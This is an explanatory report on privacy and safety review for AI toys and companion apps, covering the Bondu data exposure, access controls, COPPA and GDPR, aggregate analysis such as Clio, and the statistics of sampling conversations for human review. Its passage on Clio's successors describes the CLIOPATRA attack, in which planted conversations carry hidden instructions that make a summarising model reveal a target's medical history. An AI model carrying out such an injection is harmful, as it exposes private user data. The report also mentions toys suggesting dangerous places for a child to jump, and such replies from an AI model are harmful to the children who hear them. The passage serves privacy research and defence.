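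About half an hour into the work, Margolis noticed an unfamiliar address in the site's content security policy, a list that tells a browser which other addresses a page may load material from. The address led to a page with a Google login button, which could have been an ordinary portal for parents. Margolis logged in and reached the company's main administration console, and Thacker got in the same way.

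The console held more than 50,000 transcripts of children's conversations. According to Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026), only those that parents or staff had deleted by hand were missing, which suggests that Bondu did not delete transcripts automatically. The console also showed each toy's approximate location and let its users restart toys or change their built-in software. It did not let anyone listen through the microphone or alter a live conversation. The pair also found that anyone who guessed a child's ID number could get that child's profile from Bondu's servers.

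This happened on Saturday 10 January 2026. (Thacker's timeline gives 2025, but Hassan's letter gives 2026, and the toy was using GPT-5, which did not exist in January 2025.) Margolis emailed Bondu's support address at 4:43 pm and messaged the chief executive on LinkedIn an hour later. The full report went to the chief executive at 6:44 pm, and the console was offline by 6:54. The ten-minute response was excellent, but more than two hours had passed since the first email. Bondu fixed the faults by the next day, found a few similar ones itself, and later hired a security firm.

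Bondu said its records showed no access by anyone except the two researchers. That is reassuring only if the records go back to the day the console first went online. Hassan asked the company to explain the basis for its conclusion.

### The controls that were missing

A Google login proves only that someone owns a Google account, not that they work for Bondu. The console should have checked each login against a list of approved staff accounts and refused everyone else. This check would have kept both researchers out, and anyone at the company could have tested for it in a minute by logging in with a personal account.

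The fault with the ID numbers needed a different check. Each time someone requests a child's profile, the server should confirm that the profile belongs to that person's family. Long random ID numbers make guessing harder, but they don't replace the check, because an ID can leak.

Neither encrypting the database nor adding a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, would have helped here. The console decrypts transcripts for anyone who logs in, and the second step only confirms that strangers are using their own accounts.

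Other controls would have limited the damage. Bondu's website said that access was "strictly limited to authorized core team members", but the whole team had it. A support worker could instead see a family's transcripts only while that family has an open request, and a safety reviewer could see coded transcripts without names. Neither needs permission to change a toy's software. If every new account starts with no permissions, a stranger who gets in can't see any data.

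The console should also log who opened which transcript, and alert someone when an unknown account logs in or one account opens hundreds of conversations. These access records contain no children's words, so the maker can keep them much longer than the transcripts.

### Whether Bondu was exceptional

Other companies made mistakes similar to Bondu's. Miko's open audio files became known the following month, and Energize Lab's exposure in October was much larger. Azdoufal could reach conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active Eiliko robots, along with more than 31,000 children's profiles. To check this, The Verge's reporter bought a robot and talked to it for ten minutes. The robot said, "Your secrets are safe with me," but Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

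Companion apps have similar weaknesses. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) describes an audit of independent companion and chatbot apps on Google Play. One app's code contained the private key to the developer's Google Cloud billing project, which anyone could extract. The key would expose conversations only if the developer kept them in the same project. In another app, a malicious app on the same phone could read the user's chat history. Oversecured, which sells security scanning, did not name the apps because the flaws remained open, so outsiders can't check its findings.

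We can't estimate from these cases what share of products leak data, because researchers usually publish their findings only when they discover a problem, such as an exposed children's database. But the faults were basic enough that a buyer should ask for evidence of access controls before trusting any maker with a log.

Bondu was unusual in responding. Bliźniuk reports that Azdoufal and journalists wrote to more than ten email addresses at Energize Lab and to its employees on LinkedIn, and got no answer. The same thing happened with CloudPets, connected teddy bears that leaked children's voice messages years before toys used large language models. Hunt's *Data from connected CloudPets teddy bears leaked and ransomed* describes how someone who had found records of more than 820,000 users tried the support address, the contact for the web domain and the hosting provider. The email to the support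 address bounced and the others went unanswered. Any company that keeps children's conversations should publish an address for security reports and have someone check it, including at weekends.

Retailers may start to demand more. Amazon has removed toys by Miko, Curio and at least six other brands, according to the advocacy group Fairplay. Amazon says sellers of AI toys need its approval and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. In *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026), Fairplay's Rachel Franz said it was still unclear how Amazon would decide which toys to approve.

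## Monitoring within the limits of privacy

Good access controls keep outsiders from reading a toy's transcripts, but the company's own reviewers are also strangers to the family. A maker that wants people to review conversations must justify this even if nothing leaks.

### The case for reading and the case against

The main argument for reading conversations is that the people who hear a bad reply often can't recognise or report it. A three-year-old doesn't know which advice is dangerous, and the parents may be in another room. In a poll for Common Sense Media, 33% of parents whose children use AI toys were unsure whether the toy had ever said something inappropriate. Only 4% said that it had, while the organisation's own testers judged 27% of the toys' outputs inappropriate. The gap does not measure how much parents miss, because one figure counts families and the other counts replies,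 and some of the testers' questions were designed to probe for problems. But a company that relies on parents' complaints will clearly be slow to learn of bad replies. Reading one conversation can also lead to a fix that protects every other child with the same toy.

The argument against monitoring is that people speak freely to these products because they believe nobody is listening. When news reports in 2019 revealed that workers listened to voice assistant recordings, many users were surprised. Someone who expects their companion app conversations to be read may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and then neither the app nor anyone else can respond to them. Monitoring also affects siblings and visitors, who never agreed to it. In the invented product, one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, so someone reading at random would open about 10,000 private conversations for each harmful one.

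The case for having people read conversations seems stronger for toys than for adults' companion apps. Adults can recognise and report many bad replies, and they often have more to lose if a stranger reads their conversations. Small children are much less able to protect themselves, and their parents can consent for them. For either product, reading a reported conversation is easier to justify than reading one chosen at random, but only random reading can find failures that nobody reported and no software flagged.

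### What parents say they want

Parents worry about both the data AI toys collect and what the toys might say. SSRS's *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,004 parents of children aged 8 and under, with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. In the poll, 83% were concerned about data collection, and 42% wanted AI toys to save no data at all. The poll also found that 74% were concerned that a toy might say something inappropriate, including 48% who were very or extremely concerned.

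If every parent answered both questions, at least 16% both want no data saved and worry about what the toy says, since 42% and 74% add up to 116%. A maker can't fully satisfy those parents, because it needs a log to find the bad replies its filter missed.

The 42% figure comes from a question about saving data in general, not about safety review. A parent who imagines advertisers getting the data may answer differently from one who imagines a reviewer looking for dangerous advice. Nearly half of parents had bought or considered buying such a toy, according to Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026), so many potential customers probably hold these views. A maker could offer a setting that saves nothing and explain next to it which checks the family would lose.

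### The American children's privacy rule

The main American rule on children's data, known as COPPA after the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, does not forbid safety review. It applies to online services directed to children under 13 and to those whose operators know they are collecting such children's data. The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) amended it, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

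The *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*, whose current text is in the eCFR, defines personal information to include recordings of a child's voice and facts about the child that a company stores with an identifier such as a name. Before collecting any of this, the company must tell a parent what it will collect and how it will use it, and obtain verifiable consent. A company that plans to have staff read transcripts should say so in that notice. If staff start reading them later, the company may need to ask every parent again, because a material change in use requires new consent.

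The rule is harder to apply to outside reviewers. Parents must be able to refuse disclosure to third parties unless the disclosure is integral to the service, but a firm that only supports the service's internal operations is not a third party. Such support includes protecting "the security or integrity of the user". This seems to cover a moderation firm that works only on the maker's behalf, though the rule never mentions reading conversations for harm. The maker must also get written assurances that the firm will keep the data secure.

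Training AI on conversations is a different use of the data from checking them. The FTC's commentary includes a consent requirement for using children's data to train AI, according to Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025). A maker should therefore find out whether a company that scores its product's conversations also trains on them.

Under the rule, a company may keep a child's data only as long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purpose, and never indefinitely. The rule sets no number of days, but the company must publish a written policy that gives the purpose, the business need and a deadline for deletion. A 90-day log would be much better justified by "to investigate complaints, most of which reach us within 80 days" than by "to improve our services".

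Parents can ask to see what the company has collected, have it deleted and refuse further collection. The company may then stop serving the child. However, it cannot require more data than is reasonably necessary for the child to participate, and it is unclear whether a safety log would count as reasonably necessary.

One exception in the rule effectively prevents review. A company needs no parental consent if it collects only an audio file of a child's voice, uses it only to answer the child's request, shares it with nobody and deletes it immediately after. A company that relies on this exception can't keep the recording for a reviewer. The FTC declined a request from the industry programme kidSAFE to extend the exception to faces and other biometric data.

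### What Amazon did wrong with Alexa

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) shows how the earlier version of the rule applied to a voice assistant. More than 800,000 children had their own profiles on Amazon's Alexa. By default, Amazon kept their recordings and transcripts forever, even after a child stopped using the profile. From September 2019, users could choose automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months, but the default stayed the same.

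Amazon gave three reasons for keeping children's voice recordings: to answer their requests, to let parents review the recordings, and to improve speech recognition. The FTC replied that answering a request takes a few seconds and that the other two purposes did not require keeping recordings forever. It did not object to keeping them for a limited time.

The complaint also alleged that until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a recording, the transcript and play button disappeared from the screen, but Amazon kept the transcript and continued to use it. It further alleged that 30,000 employees had access to users' recordings between August 2018 and September 2019. About half of them had no business need for that access, and many did not work on Alexa products.

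The Department of Justice, which filed the case, said Amazon agreed to a $25 million civil penalty and a court order. The FTC said the proposed order also required Amazon to delete data. Amazon settled the allegations, so no court ruled on them, and none concerned a small team reading recordings to find harmful answers. For a maker that wants such a team, the case is mostly a warning to set a deletion date, delete the transcript along with the audio, and give access only to people who need it.

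### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which protects adults as well as children, allows safety review if the company has a legal basis for it. This could be consent, or a legitimate interest of the company that the user's own interests do not override, and a child's interests weigh especially heavily. The company must have a specific purpose, collect only the data it needs for that purpose and delete the data afterwards. If the processing is likely to be high-risk, the company must also assess the risks in advance.

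Companion apps have the most difficulty with data about health, sex life and religion, which are special categories that generally need a further legal ground such as explicit consent. Users talk about these subjects all the time, and the company can't know beforehand which conversations will include them. The simplest solution is probably to ask users for explicit consent to safety review when they sign up, but they have to be free to refuse.

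Replacing names with codes reduces the risk of a leak, but the GDPR still applies to the transcripts because the company can link them to families. Only anonymous data is exempt. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the European Data Protection Board's draft tests for anonymity, which require that nobody be able to isolate one person's record, match the data to information held elsewhere, or infer something specific and meaningful about an individual. A transcript in which a girl names her school and her brother would probably fail all three.

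### Wiretap claims

Lawmakers wrote US wiretap laws with telephone eavesdropping in mind, and plaintiffs now use those laws to sue companies that run chatbots. Federal law generally allows a participant in a conversation to record it, but California and several other states require everyone's consent to record confidential conversations.

A toy maker can argue that it takes part in its own toy's conversations, but that argument is weaker for another company that receives the words. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a case about a Google AI service that processed other companies' customer calls, a federal judge in California refused in 2025 to dismiss the claim. The judge asked whether Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes and did not require proof that it had. The ruling did not decide the case, but it gives makers a good reason to bar speech recognition, filter and monitoring companies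 by contract from using conversations for their own purposes.

Toys that record all the time can also capture conversations the maker is not part of, as when Curio's rocket picks up two people talking to each other. The parent who set up the toy may have consented, but a visiting friend has not. Wiretap law doesn't prevent a company from reviewing conversations if everyone in them consents, but it makes it risky to record people who never spoke to the toy.

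### Products whose makers cannot read the conversations

Some designs make it technically difficult or impossible for the company to read what users say. They also remove some of the checks.

If the model runs on the toy, the toy can also run a filter and a monitor that sends alerts to a parent's phone. A model small enough to run on a toy may give worse answers than a large one on a server, so it may need more checking.

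End-to-end encryption is less useful for chatbots than for messaging. When two people exchange encrypted messages, only their devices hold the keys, so the company relaying the messages can't read them. A chatbot's model is one of the two ends and normally needs the unencrypted text to produce a reply. If the model runs on the maker's ordinary servers, the maker could read the text at that point. The maker can still encrypt the saved history with a key that exists only on the parent's phone.

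In sealed cloud processing, the model runs on servers designed so that even the operator's staff cannot look inside while the servers are running. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, is a well-known example. The user's device checks a cryptographic fingerprint of the server's software and sends data only if it matches a published version. The server deletes the conversation after replying. This protects users only if the hardware and software work as promised, and researchers have broken similar hardware protections.

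| Design | Checks that remain | Checks that the maker loses |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the toy | Tests before sale; filter and monitor on the toy; conversations that parents choose to send | Sampled review; searching past conversations |
| Encrypted history, model on ordinary servers | The same tests and parents' reports; filter and monitor while the reply is being written | Sampled review of the history; searching it later |
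| Sealed cloud | The same tests and parents' reports; filter and monitor inside the sealed server; outside inspection of the published software | Sampled review; searching past conversations |

All of these designs could still send the maker some numbers, such as how many conversations the monitor flagged under each version of the system prompt. Suppose the invented product's flags rise from 100 to 150 a day when version 14 goes live. The maker would then know to test version 14, but it would not know what any child heard, how many of the 150 flags were mistakes, or how many harmful conversations were not flagged.

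Volunteers could partly solve this. If families who agree to share their transcripts account for 2% of conversations, the maker would have 4,000 a day to choose from for review. About 12 of these a month would be harmful, enough to estimate roughly what the monitor misses if someone can find them all. But the volunteers may not be typical of all families.

### How aggregate analysis works

Another approach is to let software read everything and show people only the general patterns. The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study conversations with its model Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

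1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. The system discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads sample answers from each remaining group and writes a title and short description, again without private details.
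5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still reveals something private.
6. The system arranges the groups under broader headings, which analysts can browse.

At a toy company, the conversation in which a six-year-old asked where else she could jump from might be summarized as "child asks about places to jump" and grouped with several hundred others under "Active games and playground equipment". The analyst would see only the group's title, description and size.

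In a test on 19,476 artificial chats, Clio put conversations in the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, analysing the invented product's 200,000 daily conversations would cost about $98 a day.

Aggregate analysis can also find things that a person reading single conversations would miss. Clio revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but together they exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam. Anthropic also compared Clio's groups of conversations with the flags from its safety classifiers. The classifiers had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and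 had wrongly flagged people discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

For safety work, however, Anthropic turns off some of the privacy protections. It keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check and allows results to be linked back to accounts. Only a few authorised staff can see these results, and designated members of the safety team can then read flagged conversations. A toy maker that says it uses "privacy-preserving analysis" to keep children safe should therefore explain which version it means.

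### Why a rare harm disappears

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". For example, suppose the invented product's 20 harmful conversations a day are of four kinds, and the system hides groups of fewer than 50 conversations. No kind would have enough conversations in one day to appear as its own group.

| Kind of harmful reply | Conversations a day | Days until there are 50 |
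|---|---|---|
| Suggests a dangerous place to jump from | 8 | 7 |
| Gives bad advice about medicines | 5 | 10 |
| Encourages meeting a stranger | 4 | 13 |
| Talks about sex | 3 | 17 |

In an analysis of a single day, even all 20 harmful conversations together would be too few to appear. Analysing longer periods helps, but the company would still take at least 17 days to learn about the sexual replies. With a minimum of 500 conversations, even the most common kind would take 63 days to appear. If all the harmful conversations came from one child's toy, they might never appear, because a group also needs enough different accounts.

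These waiting times are optimistic because they assume that the software puts all harmful conversations of one kind in their own group. It is more likely to mix the eight conversations about jumping with hundreds about trampolines and playgrounds, and the group's description would then not mention a window. Each conversation also belongs to only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. An hour-long conversation about dinosaurs that includes one terrible answer would probably be grouped with other conversations about dinosaurs.

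The maker could ask a more direct question, such as "Did the toy suggest anything dangerous?" Anthropic recommends fixed categories like this over open-ended groups for estimating how common something is. The question needs a "no" option, because a model that has to name a problem in every conversation will name one even when there is none. If the maker allows itself to see small counts, it might learn that there were 20 cases yesterday, but it would still have to open some of those conversations to find out whether the suggestions were really dangerous.

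### Clio's successors and how private they are

Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR design studies of about 250,000 conversations each, without seeing the conversations. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the results, and they could not.

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker might do better by exploiting the system's minimum group size. If the minimum is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations that resemble the target's and contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to reveal the target's illness. The group's description appears only if the target's conversation joins them and brings the total to 50. In tests on a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats, an attacker who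 knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract the medical history in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong.

Anthropic considers the attack possible but impractical, because it publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, samples randomly from very many conversations and has people check the results. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know enough to plant conversations at the right time. A toy company can mostly avoid the dispute by keeping its group descriptions internal, where an attacker can't read them. If it publishes them, it is probably more exposed than Anthropic, because planted conversations are more likely to be included when a product has fewer users.

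*Urania* (2025) offers a mathematical guarantee of privacy. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published results would be almost equally likely with or without any one conversation. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) explains that Urania adds noise to the sizes of groups of conversations before deciding which groups to keep, then releases noisy keyword counts for each group. A model writes the summary from those keywords. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes Urania's use on real requests to Nano Banana, Google's image generator.

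The guarantee also makes the system useless for finding a single dangerous conversation. Because one child's conversation can hardly change the results, nobody can learn from them what the toy told that child. Better software can't remove this limit without weakening the guarantee.

### What privacy controls cost Anthropic

Limits on reading users' conversations can slow repairs. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three overlapping bugs that had made Claude's answers worse. Its tests had missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that its privacy practices had "created challenges in investigating reports". According to the same passage, engineers had only limited access to conversations, especially those that users had not sent in as feedback, so they could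 not examine the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

The bugs concerned the quality of answers, not harm to users, and the quoted passage doesn't include how many days the privacy controls added to the repair. A company explaining a slow repair has some reason to mention a cause that reflects well on it. Still, the account is believable, because an engineer who can't see a fault will usually take longer to find it. A dangerous reply might get attention sooner if a monitor flagged it, since Anthropic lets some safety staff read flagged conversations. Without a flag or a report, investigators would face the same privacy controls.

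The outside studies had a similar problem. A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong categories, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says such errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's users. Anthropic removed the answers to one of Oxford's questions.

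Anthropic's engineers could read conversations that users submitted as feedback, even under the strictest limits on their access. A toy maker can offer the same exception at little expense. A button in the parents' app could let them send the maker one conversation with permission to read it, even if the maker can't open any others.

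## Sampling conversations for human review

A feedback button collects only the conversations that a parent or user thinks to send. In sampled review, the maker chooses which conversations to read. The hypothetical product's staff can read 200 a day, and what they learn depends on which 200 they read and what they look for.

### Running the review

Reviewers should read whole conversations, because harm can build up over many turns. Someone who sees only single replies could miss a companion character that slowly talks a lonely user out of seeing friends, since each reply might seem kind on its own. The maker also has to define where a conversation ends, because an AI toy may stay on all afternoon. Ending a conversation after thirty minutes of silence is workable if the rule stays the same from month to month.

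Software should draw the sample at random from all the previous day's conversations. Reviewers should not swap a garbled or very long conversation for an easier one, because the difficult ones may be the harmful ones. The sample cannot include families who turned off storage, so the results do not cover them.

Next, the maker needs a rubric, a set of written questions that every reviewer answers about every conversation. "Was this harmful?" is too vague. For a toy aimed at six-year-olds, the rubric might ask:

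1. Did the toy suggest anything that could injure the child?
2. Did it discuss sex, drugs or self-harm in a way that is unsuitable for the child's age?
3. Did it encourage the child to keep a secret from parents or to meet a stranger?
4. If the child described danger or distress, did the toy fail to suggest telling an adult?

Each question needs a few borderline examples and a "can't tell" answer. For example, a reply that suggests a window to jump from counts as a "yes" to the first question, even if the child asked for ideas. If reviewers answer "can't tell" for 10 of the 200 conversations, the maker should report those 10 separately, because some may be harmful.

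Two people should read some of the same conversations without seeing each other's answers. If 20 of the day's 200 readings are second readings, the team covers 180 conversations. Counting how often the two reviewers agree is nearly useless when harm is rare, because two people who marked every conversation harmless without reading any would agree 100% of the time.

A test set with many harmful and borderline conversations, taken from complaints and outside tests, gives a better measure of agreement. Suppose that in a set of 100, both reviewers mark the same 20 as harmful, each marks 10 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 60. They agree on 80%, but two reviewers who each marked 30% as harmful at random would still agree 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible: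 (80 − 58) / (100 − 58), or about 0.52. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A score of 0.52 is mediocre, and the usual remedy is for the reviewers to discuss their 20 disagreements and rewrite the question that caused them.

Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong. The maker can check for this by adding invented harmful conversations to the daily queue, as airport security does when it shows screeners fake images of weapons. If two people share the reading, each would see a real harmful conversation only about once in 100 days, and it is hard to stay alert for that long.

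The record of each reading should include the answers, the reviewer, the date, the model and prompt versions, and the conversation's probability of being sampled. People easily forget the last item, but they need it to estimate prevalence if some kinds of conversation are more likely to be chosen. A reviewer who finds something dangerous should report it immediately, without waiting for the monthly count.

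### How long it takes to find one

If a fraction p of conversations is harmful, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations include no harmful ones is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that they include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the hypothetical product, p is 1 in 10,000 and reviewers read 200 conversations a day.

| Days | Readings | Chance of having found at least one | Harmful conversations so far |
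|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2% | 20 |
| 7 | 1,400 | 13% | 140 |
| 30 | 6,000 | 45% | 600 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 150 | 30,000 | 95% | 3,000 |

If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and reviewers read 200 a day at random, they will take 50 days on average to find one. The wait varies widely by chance. If 20 companies had identical products and review teams, about half would find a harmful conversation by day 35, and one would probably still have found nothing after 150 days. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they recognise only 80%, the average wait rises to about 62 days.

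Random reading is even worse at catching temporary faults. Version 14 of the system prompt, which led the toy to suggest a window, was in use for 11 days. If it caused one such reply a day, reviewers who read 2,200 of the 2.2 million conversations would have had about a 1% chance of seeing any of them.

Sampling is much better at finding common problems than rare ones. A fault that affects one conversation in 100, such as a toy ignoring requests to stop, has an 87% chance of appearing in the first day's sample.

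### What a clean month proves

If reviewers find no harmful cases in n random readings, the prevalence of such cases is below 3/n with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. For a month of 6,000 readings with nothing harmful found, the upper limit is 1 in 2,000. The rule comes from setting the chance of finding no cases, (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to 5%, where p is the prevalence. For small p, the solution is n × p almost exactly equal to 3.

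For 6,000 readings, the limit is 1 in 2,000, or 100 harmful conversations a day out of 200,000. The true number at the invented product is 20 a day, and at that rate a month of readings is slightly more likely than not to find no harmful conversations. The team would need 150 days without finding one to lower the limit to 20 a day, and more than four years to lower it to two a day.

Surgeons have the same problem when a new operation has not yet gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that they use the rule of three, which works well for more than 30 cases, whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) uses proofreading as an example. Twenty pages without a typo suggest that fewer than 15% of pages have one, and 200 clean pages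 lower that limit to 1.5%. No number of clean pages lowers it to zero.

The limit is also easy to misuse as a forecast. A maker that hired enough support staff for 100 harmful conversations a day would be planning for close to the worst case. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious limits can backfire in later calculations, and recommends using all the available information. At a toy company, that includes complaints and test results. If an outside tester has already got the toy to recommend a window, a month of reviews that finds no harm mostly means that the reviewers didn't happen to draw such a conversation.

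One harmful conversation in the month's 6,000 would give a best estimate of 33 a day, with an upper limit of about 158.

### Choosing where to look

A maker can find more harmful conversations with the same staff by reading more of the kinds that are likely to be harmful. In stratified sampling, it groups conversations by facts it knows before anyone reads them, then samples each group at its own rate. It could sample long conversations at a higher rate because safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, and late-night ones because parents are probably asleep. If the product is for all ages, the maker could do the same for conversations on children's accounts.

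Suppose 10,000 of the invented product's daily conversations fit one of these descriptions, including 12 of the 20 harmful ones. The reviewers split their time equally between this group and the rest.

| Group | Conversations a day | Harmful | Read a day | Conversations each reading represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, late-night or child-account | 10,000 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| All others | 190,000 | 8 | 100 | 1,900 |

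The reviewers now find a harmful conversation every eight days on average, compared with every 50 days under random sampling. The real gain would be smaller, because long conversations take longer to read. If those in the first group took 15 minutes each, the same staff could read only 50 from each group and would find a harmful conversation every 16 days on average.

The raw results of such a sample greatly overstate the number of harmful conversations. Over 250 days, the team would make 50,000 readings and find about 31 harmful conversations, 30 of them in the first group. Applying that rate to all of the product's conversations would give an estimate of 124 harmful conversations a day. The team can correct this by counting each case as the number of conversations it represents. The 30 cases stand for 3,000 and the single case in the other group stands for 1,900, which makes 4,900 over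 250 days, or 19.6 a day, very close to the true figure of 20.

The single case strongly affects this result. Without it the estimate would be 12 a day, and with a second one it would be 27. But a purely random sample would give an estimate about as uncertain and find only about five cases in the same period. The stratified sample gives the company six times as many examples to learn from. If the company guesses wrong and the first group is no more harmful than the rest, weighting still gives an unbiased estimate, though a less precise one.

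In a flag-led sample, reviewers read the conversations that an automated monitor has marked as suspicious. They can find far more harm per hour than in a random sample, depending on how good the monitor is. But they see only what the monitor catches, so they can't tell from this sample how much harm it misses.

A maker with a monitor should therefore have people read both flagged conversations and a random or stratified sample. When flags pile up, managers will be tempted to cancel the sample because reviewers usually find nothing in it, but a sample that is too small is nearly useless for detecting rare harm. If reviewers read 50 random conversations a day and found no harm for a month, there could still be 400 harmful conversations a day.

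### What the 2019 listeners were checking

People were sampling what users said to voice assistants long before chatbots became popular, but the public mostly learned of it in 2019. That April, Bloomberg reported that Amazon employed thousands of people worldwide to listen to recordings from Alexa. The report, reprinted by Arkansas Online (2019), describes nine-hour shifts in which a reviewer handled as many as 1,000 clips, or one every 32 seconds. Reviewers transcribed and labeled speech so that the software would understand it better. One worker in Boston searched for the words "Taylor Swift" and marked that the speaker meant the singer.

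In July the Belgian broadcaster VRT reported in *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room* that Google was doing something similar. Its journalists heard more than a thousand clips, 153 of which the device had recorded by mistake. The same month, The Guardian reported that Apple's contractors were listening to Siri recordings. They checked whether the user had meant to wake Siri, whether Siri could be expected to help with the request, and whether its response was appropriate. A former contractor said the workload was more than 1,000 clips a shift, most of them a few seconds long, according to IAPP's *Former contractor offers details on listening to Siri recordings*.

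These samples were large enough that reviewers could have found a good deal of harm if they had been looking for it. Google's *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data* put the share of clips reviewed by people at around 0.2%, twice the rate at which the invented product's staff read conversations.

Some reviewers heard distressing recordings and had nowhere to report them. Two Amazon workers heard what they believed was a sexual assault. Amazon said it had procedures for distressing recordings, but two employees in Romania said that when they asked for guidance, they were told it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere. One of VRT's sources had to transcribe a clip of a woman who was clearly in distress, and had no clear guidelines on what to do. The only specific instructions those reviewers had about sensitive content concerned account numbers and passwords. Apple's contractor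 could report an accidental recording as a technical problem but had no way to report what was in it.

All three companies changed their practices within months:

- Apple suspended the programme and apologised. Apple's *Improving Siri’s privacy protections* (2019) promised to stop keeping audio by default, to review it only for users who opted in, and to let only its own employees listen.
- Google paused its reviews after a German privacy regulator began investigating, according to Day, in *Amazon Alexa users can opt out of human review*. Google's *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant* said that it would include existing users' audio only if they confirmed their consent.
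- Amazon let users opt out. It considered opting them out automatically but decided that human review was too important to Alexa, as IAPP noted in a summary of a GeekWire report.

The changes gave users more privacy but made the samples less representative of all users. None of the announcements described what a reviewer who hears someone in danger should do.

Amazon still has people review what it calls an "extremely small sample" of Alexa interactions. Reviewers may now judge Alexa's answer as well as the transcription. For example, Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* describes a reviewer deciding whether a response about a current event was accurate and appropriate.

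### Who reads chatbot conversations now

Chatbot companies often have contractors read long exchanges. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of people to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and to rate and criticise the replies. Internal documents show these reviewers teaching the model to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human.

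The contractors who review ChatGPT conversations don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's stored memories, which can hint at where the person lives (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI first uses software to remove personal details, but acknowledges that the software misses some. Anthropic also has people review conversations from users who have switched on the relevant setting, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

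Meta's contractors have read conversations much like those on a companion app. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) describes a Business Insider report based on interviews with four contractors, who said that people talked to Meta's AI as they would to a friend or romantic partner and sent it selfies and explicit photos. Meta said it limits the personal information that contractors see. *De sitter og gransker dypt intimt datamateriale* (Nag, 2026) reports that a Meta subcontractor's staff in Kenya also examined intimate video clips from customers' AI glasses to help develop AI tools.

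### Why this is not safety review

A company with hundreds of people reading conversations may still have nobody looking for harm. In the case of the girl who asked where else she could jump from, a speech reviewer would check that the software had transcribed "jump" correctly and mark the clip as a success. A contractor rating replies would probably give the window suggestion a low score, which could make a later model safer. But unless the contractor can also report the danger, nobody will warn the girl's parents or check whether other children got the same answer.

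The samples differ too, because companies that want to improve a model have good reason to pick the conversations most useful for training it. VRT found that Google sent its reviewers commands that the software had trouble analysing. That method would not single out a conversation in which a toy recognised a child's words correctly and then gave dangerous advice. If the company doesn't record how likely each conversation was to be picked, nobody can calculate from the results how common a problem is.

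The same people could do both jobs if they read whole conversations, had a safety rubric and could reach someone with the authority to act. A buyer or regulator can check whether they do by asking to see the rubric and asking what happened to the last conversation a reviewer marked as dangerous.

### Looking after reviewers and what they read

Reviewing conversations can be distressing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that Meta's content moderators in Kenya say their work damaged their mental health. They review social media posts, which can include violent videos, so their work may be more distressing than reading a random sample of toy conversations. Reviewers who read only flagged conversations would see much more harm than those who read a random sample. A maker can rotate staff between random and flagged conversations, let them stop reading when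 they need to, and pay for counselling.

Reviewers need someone they are allowed to talk to about what they read. Amazon's reviewers sometimes relieved stress by telling colleagues in an internal chat room about upsetting recordings, and they also shared amusing ones there. The maker can prevent much of this sharing by giving reviewers a supervisor to call and a reading tool that doesn't let them copy or download conversations.

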